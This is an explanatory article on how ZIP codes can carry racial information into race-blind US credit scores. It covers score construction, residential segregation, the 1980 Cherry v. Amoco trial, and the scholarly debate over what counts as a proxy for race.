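# How postal codes carry race into credit scores that never record it

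## Credit scores, postal codes and the rule against using race

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to default on a loan, which means seriously failing to repay it, often by falling 90 days or more behind. Lenders use scores to decide whom to lend to, how much and at what price. In the United States and many other countries, the law forbids lenders to base these decisions on race. Most American lenders outside the mortgage market may not ask an applicant's race, but they do know the applicant's address. Because Americans of different races often live in different neighbourhoods, a postal code carries some information about the race of the people who live there. A model that includes the code can therefore give lower scores to people in places where more Black or Hispanic people live, even though nobody has entered anyone's race. People disagree about whether such a model is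 measuring local economic conditions or using the postal code as a proxy for race.

### How a score is built

Credit scoring began as an aid to a loan officer's judgment. *Do We Still Need the Equal Credit Opportunity Act?* (Ritter, 2012) describes the "score card" of the early 1970s, on which an officer gave points for things like income, age, sex, references and "reputation". In a modern score, a statistical procedure sets the points using the records of past borrowers.

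The builder of a credit score takes a large set of credit files from one date and looks up what each borrower did afterwards. The three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect lenders' reports on how people repay, and they jointly own the scoring company VantageScore. According to its *Lender FAQs*, VantageScore built version 4.0 of its score from 15 million anonymised files from each bureau, with data from 2014 to 2016, and checked which borrowers defaulted within 24 months.

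Next the builder turns each file into features, the inputs to the model: the number of late payments, say, or the share of a card limit in use. In the traditional method, logistic regression, the model has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the chance of default, each x is a feature and each b is a weight. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the defaults and repayments in the old files as probable as possible. A feature gets a large weight if it helps to separate defaulters from the rest once the other features are in the equation, regardless of why it helps. Newer machine-learning models replace the simple sum with something more complicated, but they are also fitted to use whatever improves the prediction.

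Lenders usually convert p into points, often on a scale where a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. On a hypothetical scale, 600 points means 30 good borrowers for every bad one, and each additional 20 points doubles those odds. A score of 620 then means odds of 60 to one, or a default chance of about 1.6 per cent. A score of 580 means 15 to one, or about 6.3 per cent.

Finally, the lender sets a cut-off, the lowest score it will accept. If the cut-off is 600 and living in a certain postal code lowers an applicant's score by 20 points, the lender turns down everyone there who would otherwise have scored between 600 and 619. But some card issuers automatically approve only the best applicants and decline only the worst, and have staff decide the marginal cases, according to *Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards* (Skanderson and Ritter, 2014).

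### Bureau scores and lenders' own models

The scores that American consumers know best, mainly FICO (1989) and VantageScore (2006), are based on credit-bureau files alone. FICO states that its scores "do not consider zip code or any other data on geographic location", and its consumer list of excluded items includes "where you live", race, salary and employment history. VantageScore's *Get to Know Your Credit Score* (2022) has a similar list that also includes race and place of residence.

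VantageScore is less consistent about where the address is kept. Its *Credit Scoring 101* (2024) says that credit reports leave out the address, but its *Consumer FAQs* list current and former addresses among the contents of a credit file and say that a file and a report are the same thing. The *FAQs* are correct, because the bureaus do hold the address, although the scoring model does not use it as an input. Both companies keep their formulas secret, so the claim that their models leave out the address depends on their own statements, which they make without qualification.

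Many lenders also build custom models fitted to their own customers and products. These may combine a bureau score with other information, including facts from the application form. Skanderson and Ritter (2014) name geographic location and income as two variables "sometimes considered" for such models. Some models have since grown much larger. Examiners from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, found auto lenders whose models used more than a thousand variables, many of them new to credit scoring. According to the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), these lenders had no process for adequately reviewing the variables for discrimination risk before using them. The CFPB did not publish the variables, and lenders rarely publish theirs, so it is hard to know how many models use location today.

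Testing FICO or VantageScore therefore does not test a model that uses postal codes.

### The forms location takes in a model

A model can use location without having a field labelled "postal code". The common forms are these:

- **The raw code.** The builder treats each code as a category with its own weight. The United States has tens of thousands of ZIP codes, as Americans call their postal codes, so many of these weights would rest on a handful of borrowers.
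- **The first digits.** Cutting a five-digit ZIP code to three digits pools neighbouring codes into a region with far more borrowers in it. The online lender LendingClub supplies investors with loan listings in this form, giving the borrower's state and the first three digits. An investor can build a model on those digits. The listings do not reveal whether LendingClub's own model uses them.
- **The area's past default rate.** The builder replaces the code with a single number, the share of earlier borrowers there who defaulted. Statisticians call this target encoding.
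- **Facts about the area.** The code serves as a key for looking up local income, house prices or unemployment. The builder attaches those figures to the applicant's record and can then delete the code.

VantageScore has done the last of these, but in a study rather than in its score. When it tested the score on mortgages, it could use the median income of homeowners in a borrower's ZIP code if the borrower's file listed no income. Data on larger areas can be joined to loan records in the same way. In *Dataset from the US Peer-to-peer Lending Platform with Macroeconomic Variables*, Nigmonov (2021) attached state-level data to 2.7 million LendingClub loans.

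Skanderson and Ritter argue that location may be only a convenient stand-in for some economic condition or a difference in state law, and that a lender that can measure the condition directly should do so instead of using the "blunt instrument" of geography. They expect this to improve prediction and lower legal risk, but they don't test it. But local income and house prices also differ between Black and white neighbourhoods, so using them in place of postal codes may leave much of the racial pattern intact.

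How finely a postal code divides people depends on what it was designed for. The US Post Office Department introduced ZIP codes in 1963 to speed up mail sorting. A ZIP code is essentially a set of delivery routes. The first three digits stand for a regional sorting centre and the last two for a local post office or delivery zone. Some codes belong to one large building or a bank of post-office boxes, while others cover more than 100,000 people.

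The Census Bureau draws census tracts to publish statistics about neighbourhoods, and it aims for about 4,000 residents in each, within a range of roughly 1,200 to 8,000. The areas it constructs to approximate ZIP codes average about 10,000 residents. A typical ZIP code therefore holds as many people as two or three tracts, and it can combine a mostly Black neighbourhood with a mostly white one. A tract is usually a better guide to a resident's race, but applicants write their ZIP code on the form. A full British postcode covers only about 15 addresses, so a result about American ZIP codes may not hold for British postcodes.

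### The rule against using race

When Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, it banned discrimination based only on sex and marital status. Ritter recounts that many in Congress thought a narrow bill would pass faster, and that some pointed to older laws that already gave partial protection against racial discrimination. The Fair Housing Act of 1968, for example, covered mortgages, but no law yet allowed the federal government to act against racial discrimination in other consumer lending. Congress added race to the Act in 1976, along with colour, religion, national origin, age and the receipt of public assistance.

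Witnesses at congressional hearings described how hard it was for Black applicants to get credit. Congress also had the 1972 report of a national commission on consumer finance, which did not rule out that differences in income, rather than race, explained the differences in the credit people were offered.

Under the Act, a lender may not make race a feature in a scoring model. Regulation B, which implements the Act, also generally bars lenders from asking about race. The main exception is for mortgage lenders, who collect the information and report it to the government, which uses it to look for discrimination, but who may not use it in scoring. A credit card company usually has no record of its applicants' race. Almost every American credit model is therefore race-blind, meaning that it has no race field when the lender builds or uses it. The Act does not mention postal codes, so regulators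 and courts have had to decide how it applies to them, and the federal rules changed in 2026.

A lender without race data cannot easily check whether its model treats racial groups alike, and the usual remedy is to estimate race from the address. VantageScore's *Testing Methodologies for Credit Score Models to Identify Statistical Bias* (2014) describes a test that took a random sample of one million cardholders and assigned each the racial make-up of their ZIP code. In a ZIP code where 30 per cent of households were African American and 20 per cent Hispanic, every cardholder counted as 0.3 of an African American, 0.2 of a Hispanic and 0.5 of neither. The company then compared the groups' default rates within narrow bands of the score. The differences were not statistically significant in any of the 15 bands, and VantageScore concluded that the score had no statistical bias.

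The method understates real differences between races. In an invented example, 40 per cent of Black borrowers with a given score default, compared with 30 per cent of other borrowers with the same score. Half of all these borrowers live in a ZIP code that is 70 per cent Black and half in one that is 10 per cent Black. The weighting would put the two default rates at about 36 and 32.5 per cent, shrinking the gap from ten points to less than four. The method can also overstate a difference. If everyone in the first ZIP code defaults more often, whatever their race, because a large local employer has closed, the calculation counts part of that increase as a difference between races. A ZIP code is a rough substitute for a race field in a test, for much the same reasons that its role in a score is hard to interpret.

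### How American neighbourhoods came to be divided

A postal code can indicate race because people of different races have mostly lived apart in American cities, and much of this separation was deliberate. As Black families moved from the rural South to cities in the early twentieth century, some city governments passed laws that assigned blocks by race. The Supreme Court struck these laws down in 1917. White owners and developers turned to racial covenants, clauses in property deeds that forbade sale or rental to Black people and often to other groups. Courts enforced the covenants until the Supreme Court stopped them in 1948. Estate agents steered Black buyers away from white areas, and white residents sometimes used violence against those who moved in anyway.

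Mortgage lending deepened the division. The Federal Housing Administration, set up in 1934, insured mortgages against default, which made long loans with small deposits widely available. Its manual for appraisers treated racial mixing as a risk to property values and recommended racial covenants. Most of the insured loans went to white buyers, many of them in new suburbs. Lenders' refusal to serve certain neighbourhoods, typically those where minorities lived, became known as redlining. The Fair Housing Act outlawed it in 1968, but by then white families had received three decades of subsidies for buying homes, and a house is the largest asset that most American families own. Families with less wealth have less to fall back on when they lose a job or fall ill. This history may therefore help to explain why a ZIP code predicts default as well as race. *Discriminatory Effects of Credit Scoring*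 (2021), a paper from the National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group, traces a "dual credit market" in the United States to this discrimination.

The word "redlining" recalls a set of federal maps whose influence historians dispute. In the late 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, an agency that refinanced the mortgages of people at risk of losing their homes, graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities and coloured the lowest grade red. Black neighbourhoods nearly always got that grade. Kenneth Jackson, in *Crabgrass Frontier* (1985), argued that the agency's grading system shaped the practice of private lenders and the Federal Housing Administration. Amy Hillier, in *Redlining and the Home Owners' Loan Corporation* (2003), replied that few lenders had access to the maps and that many had avoided such areas before the maps existed.

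Later work with better data has not settled the matter. In a 2021 study of the maps' effects, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder compared the two sides of the boundaries and found that the lower-graded side became more segregated and had lower home ownership for decades afterwards. Fishback and colleagues studied the loans of the 1930s and found that the Federal Housing Administration was already passing over Black neighbourhoods before the maps could have guided it. Both groups accept that lenders and the federal government withheld mortgages from Black neighbourhoods, but they disagree about the maps' role.

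## Cherry v. Amoco, the 1980 trial over ZIP codes in a credit score

In 1978, two years after Congress added race to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Carolyn Cherry of Atlanta sued Amoco Oil over the use of ZIP codes in its credit score. Amoco had refused her a card to buy petrol on credit and gave three reasons: her level of income, her type of bank references and "our credit experience in your immediate geographical area", which meant her ZIP code. Cherry was white, but most people in her ZIP code were not. She argued that because Black and white people in Atlanta lived apart, judging applicants by ZIP code amounted to judging them by race.

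Orinda Dale Evans, a federal judge in Atlanta, wrote two opinions in the case. In November 1979 she allowed Cherry to sue, and in June 1980, after a two-day trial without a jury, she ruled for Amoco. The second opinion explains what it would take to prove that a lender's use of postal codes harms Black applicants, and why that proof is hard to get.

### How Amoco rated ZIP codes

According to *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co* (Evans, 1980), Amoco's computer scored each application on 38 factors, including the applicant's income, the applicant's occupation, and Amoco's past experience with customers in the applicant's ZIP code. It accepted everyone whose total reached the pass mark and automatically rejected everyone else.

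Amoco used a coarse form of target encoding. It rated each ZIP code from 1 to 5 and gave low ratings to those where it had had trouble with late payment. A 3 had no effect on an application, while a 1 or a 2 counted against it. In the Atlanta area the ratings could hurt applicants but rarely help them, because no ZIP code there had a 5 and only one had a 4.

Cherry's ZIP code, 30310, had a rating of 1. Nobody disputed that she would have received the card if the rating had been 3 or higher and everything else on her application had been the same.

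### Whether a white applicant could sue

Amoco first tried to have the case dismissed, arguing that Cherry did not belong to the race she said it was discriminating against. No court had yet decided whether such a person could sue under the Act. Evans (1979), in *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co*, held that she could. The Act forbids a lender to discriminate against "any applicant" on the basis of race, without specifying the applicant's own race, and lets any "aggrieved applicant" sue. If Amoco was discriminating against Black people by marking down the places where they lived, it was also hurting white people who lived there.

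Evans relied partly on a Supreme Court decision from earlier that year, *Gladstone, Realtors v. Village of Bellwood*. In that case, residents accused estate agents of steering Black buyers towards their neighbourhood and white buyers away from it. Many of the residents were white, and the Court let them sue because the steering affected the neighbourhood where they lived.

Scoring applicants by ZIP code can also lower the scores of white people who live in mostly Black neighborhoods, as Cherry did. A lender that marked down Black applicants directly would not have marked her down.

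### Proving discrimination without proving intent

Cherry did not have to show that Amoco meant to discriminate. Evans accepted that Cherry could rely on the "effects test", now usually called disparate impact. The Supreme Court had set out this test for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). The employer in that case required a high-school diploma for certain jobs, which ruled out a much larger share of Black applicants than white ones. The Court held that the employer had to show that the diploma was related to job performance, even if it had not meant to discriminate.

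Congressional reports on the 1976 amendments and a footnote in Regulation B were written on the assumption that courts would use the same test for credit. In *The Attorney General's Report to Congress* (1980), the Department of Justice, which had filed a brief on Cherry's side, interpreted the 1979 opinion as having settled the point. Evans still treated the question as open at the trial. She decided it in Cherry's favour because the Act would otherwise help only in the rare cases where a lender openly gave a forbidden reason. She also thought lending discrimination was more likely to be unintentional than intentional.

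The test usually compares the share of Black people among all applicants with their share among those accepted. Amoco could not supply those figures, because Regulation B barred it from asking about race. Evans acknowledged that this would make a statistical case "quite difficult" for a plaintiff.

### The scattergram and why it failed

Cherry's only witness apart from herself was a sociologist. Her lawyer gave him a list of the ZIP codes beginning with 303 that Amoco had rated 1 or 2, and the share of applications it had accepted from each. He used the 1970 census to estimate the percentage of non-white residents in each area, and plotted it against the acceptance rate on a scattergram. Acceptance rates tended to be lower where the non-white share was higher. Evans called the correlation significant.

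Amoco's witnesses disputed the population figures. They also argued that even correct figures would prove nothing about how the ZIP code ratings affected Black applicants. Evans agreed with the second argument for two reasons.

One problem was that the acceptance rates reflected all 38 factors. If people in the mostly Black areas had lower incomes, Amoco would have accepted fewer of them even without rating ZIP codes, and the scattergram might have looked much the same. The choice of areas made this worse, because every area on the plot had a rating of 1 or 2, and there were no neutral areas for comparison.

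To isolate the effect of the ratings, someone would have had to rescore the same applications with every area set to 3 and count how many more people passed. The undisputed evidence about Cherry's own application was such a test for one person. Evans's opinion does not mention anyone trying it on the other applications.

The other reason was that the sociologist had counted the residents of each area, not the people who applied for a card. Car owners have more use for a petrol card, and the car owners in a neighbourhood may not have the same racial mix as its residents overall. Cherry was a white applicant from a mostly non-white area. If many applicants from such areas were white, a low acceptance rate there would be weak evidence of how Amoco treated Black applicants. Courts had accepted figures for the general population in place of figures for applicants in some employment cases, but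 Cherry had not shown why that would be reasonable here.

Amoco's records could have resolved the objection about the 38 factors, but the one about the applicants was harder to resolve because nobody had recorded their race.

### The tests that Evans proposed

After rejecting Cherry's argument, Evans considered whether the evidence supported a different one. She reasoned that a ZIP code could correlate so closely with race that it became "a mere substitute for consideration of the applicant's race". Her example was a city where virtually all white people lived in areas with neutral or high ratings and virtually all Black people lived in areas with low ones. She did not say how strong the correlation would have to be. Her test also did not address why the ZIP code predicted late payment, which later statistical tests for proxies are designed to determine.

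Evans found no such pattern in Atlanta. Amoco had given low ratings to every mostly non-white area with a 303 code, but also to a larger number of mostly white ones. Of the people living in the low-rated 303 areas, 60 per cent were white and 40 per cent were Black.

She then described a less extreme way the ratings could discriminate. Black people of all incomes might be concentrated in the same few areas because they could not get housing elsewhere, or believed they could not, while white people with good incomes lived in areas with better ratings. A Black applicant with a good income would then be more likely to have a low-rated ZIP code than a white applicant with the same income.

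Evans explained how to check this. The test was to take people who were "income-qualified", meaning that they met the median income of Amoco's applicants, and compare the shares of Black and white people in this group who lived in low-rated areas. If the ratings penalised a high percentage of the Black people and only a low percentage of the white people, Cherry would have established a prima facie case, one that succeeds unless the other side answers it. Amoco would then have had to show that the ratings made its scoring system more predictive. That might not have been difficult, because it based the ratings on its own customers' payment records, but the case never reached that stage.

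Neither side had given the court the data for this comparison. Evans noted some contrary evidence: Amoco had given a 2 to Buckhead and to the ZIP code that included Ansley Park and Brookwood Hills, all well known as white areas with moderate to high incomes. These examples show that the ratings penalised some white people with good incomes, but not what share of them were penalised. On 11 June 1980, Evans entered judgment for Amoco.

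### Why a white majority does not rule out a disparity

The ratings affected Black and white people equally only if the same share of each group in the region lived in a low-rated area. Sixty per cent of people in those areas were white, but white people were also a large majority of the region, so that figure alone does not show that the effect was equal.

The following calculation is not in Evans's opinion. Let L be the number of people in the low-rated areas, B the number of Black people in the whole region and W the number of white people. A Black resident's chance of living in a low-rated area is 0.4L / B, and a white resident's chance is 0.6L / W. Dividing one by the other gives the relative chance:

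(0.4L / B) ÷ (0.6L / W) = ⅔ × (W / B)

The low-rated areas had 1.5 white residents for every Black one. If the region as a whole had three white residents for every Black one, Black residents were twice as likely as white residents to live in a low-rated area. The chances would be equal only if the region had the same mix as the low-rated areas.

Evans defined Atlanta as seven counties: Fulton, DeKalb, Cobb, Clayton, Gwinnett, Douglas and Rockdale. The present 29-county metropolitan area, a rough substitute for those seven, was 22.2 per cent non-white in 1970, according to Georgia State University's *The Changing Face of Atlanta* (2017). That is about 3.5 white residents for every non-white one. Almost all of Atlanta's non-white residents were Black. The Census Bureau's table for *Georgia* lists 255,051 Black residents, 240,503 white residents and fewer than 1,500 others in the city itself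 in 1970. With a ratio of 3.5, Black residents of the region were about 2.3 times as likely as white residents to live in a low-rated area. The ratio of white to non-white residents in the seven counties may differ somewhat, but it would have to be less than half as large for the disparity to disappear.

In a footnote to the opinion, Evans accepted that close to 70 per cent of the seven counties' Black population lived in "these zip code areas", which appears to mean the mostly non-white ones, all of them low-rated. Suppose the region had 1,000 Black residents and 3,500 white ones. If 700 of the Black residents lived in low-rated areas, the 60 to 40 split would mean that 1,050 white residents did too, or 30 per cent of the white population. By this estimate, Amoco's ratings counted against about seven in ten Black residents and three in ten white residents.

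The true gap may have been smaller. The 60 to 40 split covers only ZIP codes beginning with 303, which included most of Fulton County and northern DeKalb. If Amoco also gave low ratings to mostly white suburbs further out, those ratings affected more white people than this estimate includes.

The calculation also covers all residents, whatever their income and whether or not they wanted a petrol card, so it would not have passed the test Evans proposed. But the housing pattern she was concerned about was plausible. Georgia State University calculated that in 1970, 77.4 per cent of either white or non-white residents in the region's ten central counties would have had to move to a different district for the two groups to be evenly spread. To complete the test, Cherry would have needed figures on income by race in each ZIP code, and evidence that the people who met Amoco's income standard resembled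 the people who applied.

### Settlements, hearings and a wider objection

Amoco had agreed to stop using ZIP codes before it won the case. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, had brought its own charges against the company. On 1 May 1980, the day after the trial ended, The Christian Science Monitor's *For the Record (2)* reported that Amoco would pay a civil penalty of $200,000 and drop ZIP codes from its credit card decisions. Between 30,000 and 50,000 people it had refused might become eligible for accounts.

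The government's complaint alleged that Amoco's use of ZIP codes in effect discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants, according to the Federal Trade Commission's annual report (1980). The complaint also accused Amoco of discriminating against women by treating alimony, child support and part-time earnings less favourably than other income. The penalty therefore covered more than ZIP codes. Because Amoco settled, no court ruled on the evidence.

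The retailer Montgomery Ward had given up ZIP codes a year earlier. On 29 May 1979, the Department of Justice filed a suit that the Federal Trade Commission had prepared, together with a consent decree (a court-enforceable settlement). The decree barred the company from using ZIP codes "or similar geographic factors" to evaluate applications, and Montgomery Ward agreed to pay $175,000. The charges that the Department listed concerned the reasons the company gave rejected applicants, not race. Some reasons were inaccurate or too vague, some named factors the company had not considered, and others left out factors it had considered. The decree applied only to Montgomery Ward, so other lenders could still use ZIP codes.

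On 4 and 5 June 1979, a week after the Montgomery Ward decree, a Senate subcommittee also examined the practice in hearings on a bill, S. 15. The U.S. Senate published the hearings as *Credit card redlining* (1979).

Some critics of credit scoring also objected to it on grounds other than race. Capon (1978), in *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants*, accepted that point-scoring systems may be objective but argued that they also let lenders discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. Cherry could have made the same complaint, since Amoco had refused her because of how other people in her ZIP code had paid their bills, and so could any of the white residents, who were 60 per cent of the population in the low-rated areas. But the Act forbids discrimination only on the grounds it lists, and where a person lives is not one of them. If Amoco's ratings had affected people of every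 race equally, Cherry would have had no claim of discrimination, however unfair it was to judge her by her neighbours.

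## Three views of what a postal code does in a credit score

Cherry's case depended on whether Amoco's ratings harmed Black applicants in one city, but people also disagree about what a postal code does in any credit score. Some see it as a stand-in for race and want to bar it. Others see it as a measure of local economic risk that lenders should be free to use. Several legal scholars think it is a mistake to argue over a single feature, because the rest of an applicant's file also carries information about race.

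In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 borrowers in each of two ZIP codes, East and West. Seven in ten borrowers in East are Black, compared with one in ten in West. In the past, 10 per cent of borrowers defaulted in East and 4 per cent in West. The lender's race-blind model therefore gives people in East lower scores than people in West whose files are otherwise the same.

### The code as a stand-in for race

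People who want to bar postal codes from credit scores base their argument on residential segregation. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) quotes the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who calls the ZIP code "a proxy for race in our segregated society". Upstart, an online lender, accepts part of this argument. Its guide *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* warns that ZIP codes "can be a close proxy for race". The Federal Trade Commission took a similar position earlier, in its complaint against Amoco.

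In the example, marking down East lowers the scores of everyone who lives there, including 700 of the lender's 800 Black borrowers but only 300 of its 1,200 other borrowers. The lender could not lawfully mark people down for being Black, and opponents of using postal codes think it should not do much the same thing through their addresses. Tschantz finds the same principle in writing about employers and insurers, who should not do indirectly what the law forbids them to do directly.

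Some proposals cover far more than postal codes. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) describes a model bill by Mikella Hurley and Julius Adebayo that would prohibit credit scores that give significant weight to any data that, alone or in combination, are highly correlated with race or certain other characteristics.

Civil-rights groups add that public policy helped make some neighbourhoods poor. Upturn (2022), a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, argued that algorithms "carry forward the legacy" of policies that segregated communities of colour and deprived them of investment. Its example was the formulas that cities such as Detroit and Indianapolis use to rate the "market strength" of neighbourhoods when deciding where to direct subsidies and tax breaks. The argument also applies to a ZIP code's default rate if those policies are part of the reason the rate is high.

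The best argument for a ban is that 90 of every 100 borrowers in East repaid, and the model marks them all down because of the other ten. A defender of the model could answer that every credit score relies on other people's records. The weight on a late payment, for example, comes from what happened to earlier borrowers who paid late. But the late payment is the applicant's own. When a lender uses an area's default rate, other people's behaviour determines both the weight and the number it applies to, and an applicant can do little about either except move house.

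A Finnish tribunal accepted a similar argument in a case that Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) analyse in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*. A bank had refused a man credit for online purchases. Its scoring system grouped people by sex, age, first language and place of residence, and awarded points based on the share of each group with bad credit records. The bank did not ask about his income. The tribunal held that a lender must assess the applicant's own credit behaviour, income and assets, and may not rely solely on statistics about "the behaviour and characteristics of others". It rejected the use of place of residence because the bank had no evidence that general data about an area "would prove anything" about whether one resident could repay.

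This decision would not necessarily stop a lender that combined a postal code with a full credit file and could show that the code improved its predictions. The Finnish bank had done neither. As in Cherry's case, the argument about neighbours is also not enough under discrimination law unless there is a racial pattern.

### The code as a measure of local risk

Supporters of using postal codes answer that local conditions affect repayment. When a large employer closes, people nearby lose their jobs. When local house prices fall, owners who cannot keep up with a mortgage may be unable to pay it off by selling. Amoco's ratings relied on the same idea. Skanderson and Ritter hold a cautious version of this view, but would rather lenders measured local conditions directly.

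Gillis cites a 2016 study by Hurst, Keys, Seru and Vavra, which found large regional differences in the risk of mortgage default. She concludes that even ZIP codes, the standard example of a proxy for race, probably contain real information about default. But regions are much larger than ZIP codes, so the study does not establish that two neighbourhoods in the same city differ in default risk for local economic reasons.

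If they do, a ban makes loans more expensive for borrowers in West. Suppose the lender makes one-year loans, loses the whole amount when a borrower defaults, and charges just enough interest to break even. If it can tell East from West, it has to charge 11.1 per cent in East and 4.2 per cent in West. If it cannot, and nothing else in the files separates the two groups, it has to charge everyone about 7.5 per cent. Borrowers in West then pay about 80 per cent more interest than before. If some of them switch to another lender, the average risk of the remaining borrowers rises, and so does the rate.

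Opponents of a ban are right that it makes credit more expensive for good borrowers in West. But it also cuts the interest rate by more than three percentage points for borrowers in East, nine in ten of whom repay. Part of the American mortgage market already works like this. Hurst and colleagues found that the government-sponsored enterprises, which buy mortgages from lenders, did not vary their prices by region even though the risk varied. In effect, borrowers in safer regions subsidised those in riskier ones.

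Less accurate scores can also hurt the people a ban is meant to help. Gillis argues that when lenders cannot estimate risk accurately, they may refuse to lend to vulnerable borrowers at all instead of charging them more. Upstart makes a related argument that using more kinds of information improves both accuracy and access to credit across all demographic groups, though it would first screen the information for proxies.

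Whether it is legitimate to use a postal code may also depend on the decision. Sargeant and Magnusson compare home insurance with university admission. An insurer that covers floods can use a ZIP code to estimate how likely a claim is, because the code indicates the land's topography and history of flooding. An address has no bearing on an applicant's merit, so in university admission the code is probably a proxy for race or social class. Their test is whether the feature would belong in a true account of what produces the outcome. They also ask whether another feature would predict the outcome equally well with less correlation to a protected attribute.

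Credit falls somewhere between the two. A factory closure helps explain why people default, much as a river helps explain why houses flood. But a flood reaches most of the houses on low ground, while a closure leaves many local people in work, and a lender can ask applicants whether they have a job. The comparison with flood insurance works better for mortgages than for credit cards, because a mortgage lender recovers its money after a default by selling the house, and the price of the house depends on its location.

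### The rest of the file

Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, thinks both sides are arguing about the wrong thing. The "input fallacy" of her title is the belief that lenders can make a model non-discriminatory by controlling its inputs. Most features lenders use, including income, are correlated with race. In data on mortgage applicants in Boston, she found that the ordinary contents of the file, taken together, identified Black borrowers more accurately than the census version of the ZIP code did. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) makes the same general point that several features can reveal race in combination even if none reveals much alone.

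Gillis thinks a list of approved features would not solve the problem either. If regulators allowed only traditional features, people with little credit history would lose the chance to qualify on other evidence, such as how they manage everyday payments. If regulators allowed only features obviously connected to repayment, they would be relying on intuition, because nobody fully understands why people default.

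She would test what the model does. The lender builds its model and sets its prices however it likes. A regulator then runs the model on hypothetical borrowers whose race it knows, and examines the prices that each group would pay. Gillis and Spiess (2019) explain in *Big Data and Discrimination* that this is possible because an algorithm is a fixed rule that anyone with access can apply to new cases, whereas a loan officer's reasons are hard to inspect. The regulator can run the test before the lender makes any loans, and can keep its test data secret so that the lender cannot prepare for it.

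The regulator could ask whether the model treats similar borrowers alike, whatever their race, but it must first decide which differences between borrowers count. Suppose that two applicants have the same income and debts, but one lives in East and the other in West, and the applicant in East gets a lower score. That score can be discrimination only if the regulator decides that location is not a legitimate difference. Gillis acknowledges that this is a moral choice rather than a statistical one, so her test does not settle the dispute over postal codes. The regulator could instead ask whether a new model widens or narrows the gap between racial groups compared with a baseline, such as the lender's previous model. That avoids the question about location, but someone has to choose the baseline.

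Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, would have courts compare models. He would ban a feature outright only if it was a perfect or near-perfect substitute for a protected attribute, which he thinks is rare. East would not qualify, because three in ten of its borrowers are not Black. In other cases, he thinks a lender should choose a model without ZIP codes if it predicts repayment as well as one that uses them. His example is a lender that relies heavily on ZIP codes in its own model when it could use an ordinary credit score at a similar cost.

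To compare models in general, Fagan proposes "proxy power", which is roughly the share of the variation in repayment that race explains indirectly, through the model's features. In one hypothetical comparison, two models are both 95 per cent accurate, but one has a proxy power of 8 per cent and the other 5 per cent, so the lender should use the model with the lower proxy power. The rule is less helpful when the fairer model is also less accurate. Fagan suggests that lawmakers could cap proxy power as they learn more about how features behave.

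Other scholars would change how lenders fit the model. Fagan imagines a bank that predicts default from two facts, a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both facts stop being predictive, because they only indicated who was divorced. Pope and Sydnor propose a method that uses this effect. The builder includes the protected attribute when estimating the weights, then removes its influence when scoring applicants. If a postal code predicted default only because of race, its weight would fall to zero. Most American lenders outside the mortgage market do not have the race data to do this, and it is unclear whether the law would let them.

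### What counts as a proxy

People who disagree about whether postal codes are proxies often define "proxy" differently. Two explanations for the default rates in East and West show how the definitions differ. In the first, a factory in East has closed, so everyone there is more likely to default, whatever their race. In the second, the neighbourhood makes no difference, and Black borrowers default more often wherever they live because they have less family wealth to fall back on, and the lender does not record wealth.

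| Share of borrowers who default | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| All borrowers, on either explanation | 10% | 4% |
| Factory closure: Black borrowers | 10% | 4% |
| Factory closure: other borrowers | 10% | 4% |
| Wealth gap: Black borrowers | 13% | 13% |
| Wealth gap: other borrowers | 3% | 3% |

The lender's race-blind model has only the information in the top row. It therefore gives the postal code the same weight whichever explanation is right, so nobody can tell which one is right by inspecting the model.

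**Any correlated feature.** On the broadest definition, a proxy is any feature that is correlated with race. The postal code is a proxy on both explanations, and so is nearly everything else in a credit file. Upstart rejects this definition because it would include traditional credit scores. The definition can also give odd results. In Tschantz's example, a genetic test for sickle-cell anaemia would count as a proxy for race because the gene variant that causes the disease is more common in some racial groups, even though doctors use the test to detect the disease. The correlation also depends on the population. A postal code might be strongly correlated with race in Atlanta but hardly at all in a more integrated city, and a lender may use the same model in both.

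**A feature that is useful because of the correlation.** Prince and Schwarcz, two law professors, say proxy discrimination occurs when a practice affects a protected group more than others and is useful to the discriminator "at least in part" for that reason. By this definition, the postal code is a proxy if the wealth gap explains the default rates, because it then predicts default only by indicating who is likely to be Black. It is not a proxy if the factory closure explains them. Comparing borrowers of the same race shows which explanation is right. Black borrowers in East will still default more often than Black borrowers in West if the cause is the factory closure, but equally often if it is the wealth gap.

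Upstart tests its own features in this way, but it calls a feature a proxy only if its predictive power comes "mostly" from its correlation with race. If both explanations were partly right, and two-thirds of the gap between East and West remained among borrowers of the same race, Prince and Schwarcz would still call the postal code a proxy, but Upstart would not. Upstart also has to estimate its applicants' race, and does so from their surnames and locations. This is a particular problem for testing a postal code, because the code helps determine the race Upstart assigns to an applicant.

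Bartlett and co-authors, whose definition Kumar and colleagues quote, say a lender should not use a postal code that is still correlated with race after accounting for the things that determine whether someone can repay. These include income and how secure it is, wealth, debts and living costs. The test removes from the postal code whatever these things explain, then checks whether the remainder is correlated with race.

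If the factory explanation is right, the result of the test depends on what the researcher knows about borrowers. A good measure of job security would account for the difference between East and West, leaving nothing to correlate with race. If the researcher knows only current incomes, the code fails, because East is still mostly Black. If the wealth explanation is right, the code fails unless Black and white borrowers with the same finances live in the same places. Judge Evans proposed a similar test in Cherry's case, using income alone.

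Bartlett and co-authors later proposed a stricter version. It splits each feature into a part that predicts default and a part that does not, and bars the feature if the second part is correlated with race. Gillis objects that even traditional features would probably fail this test, and that lenders might have to stop setting individual prices.

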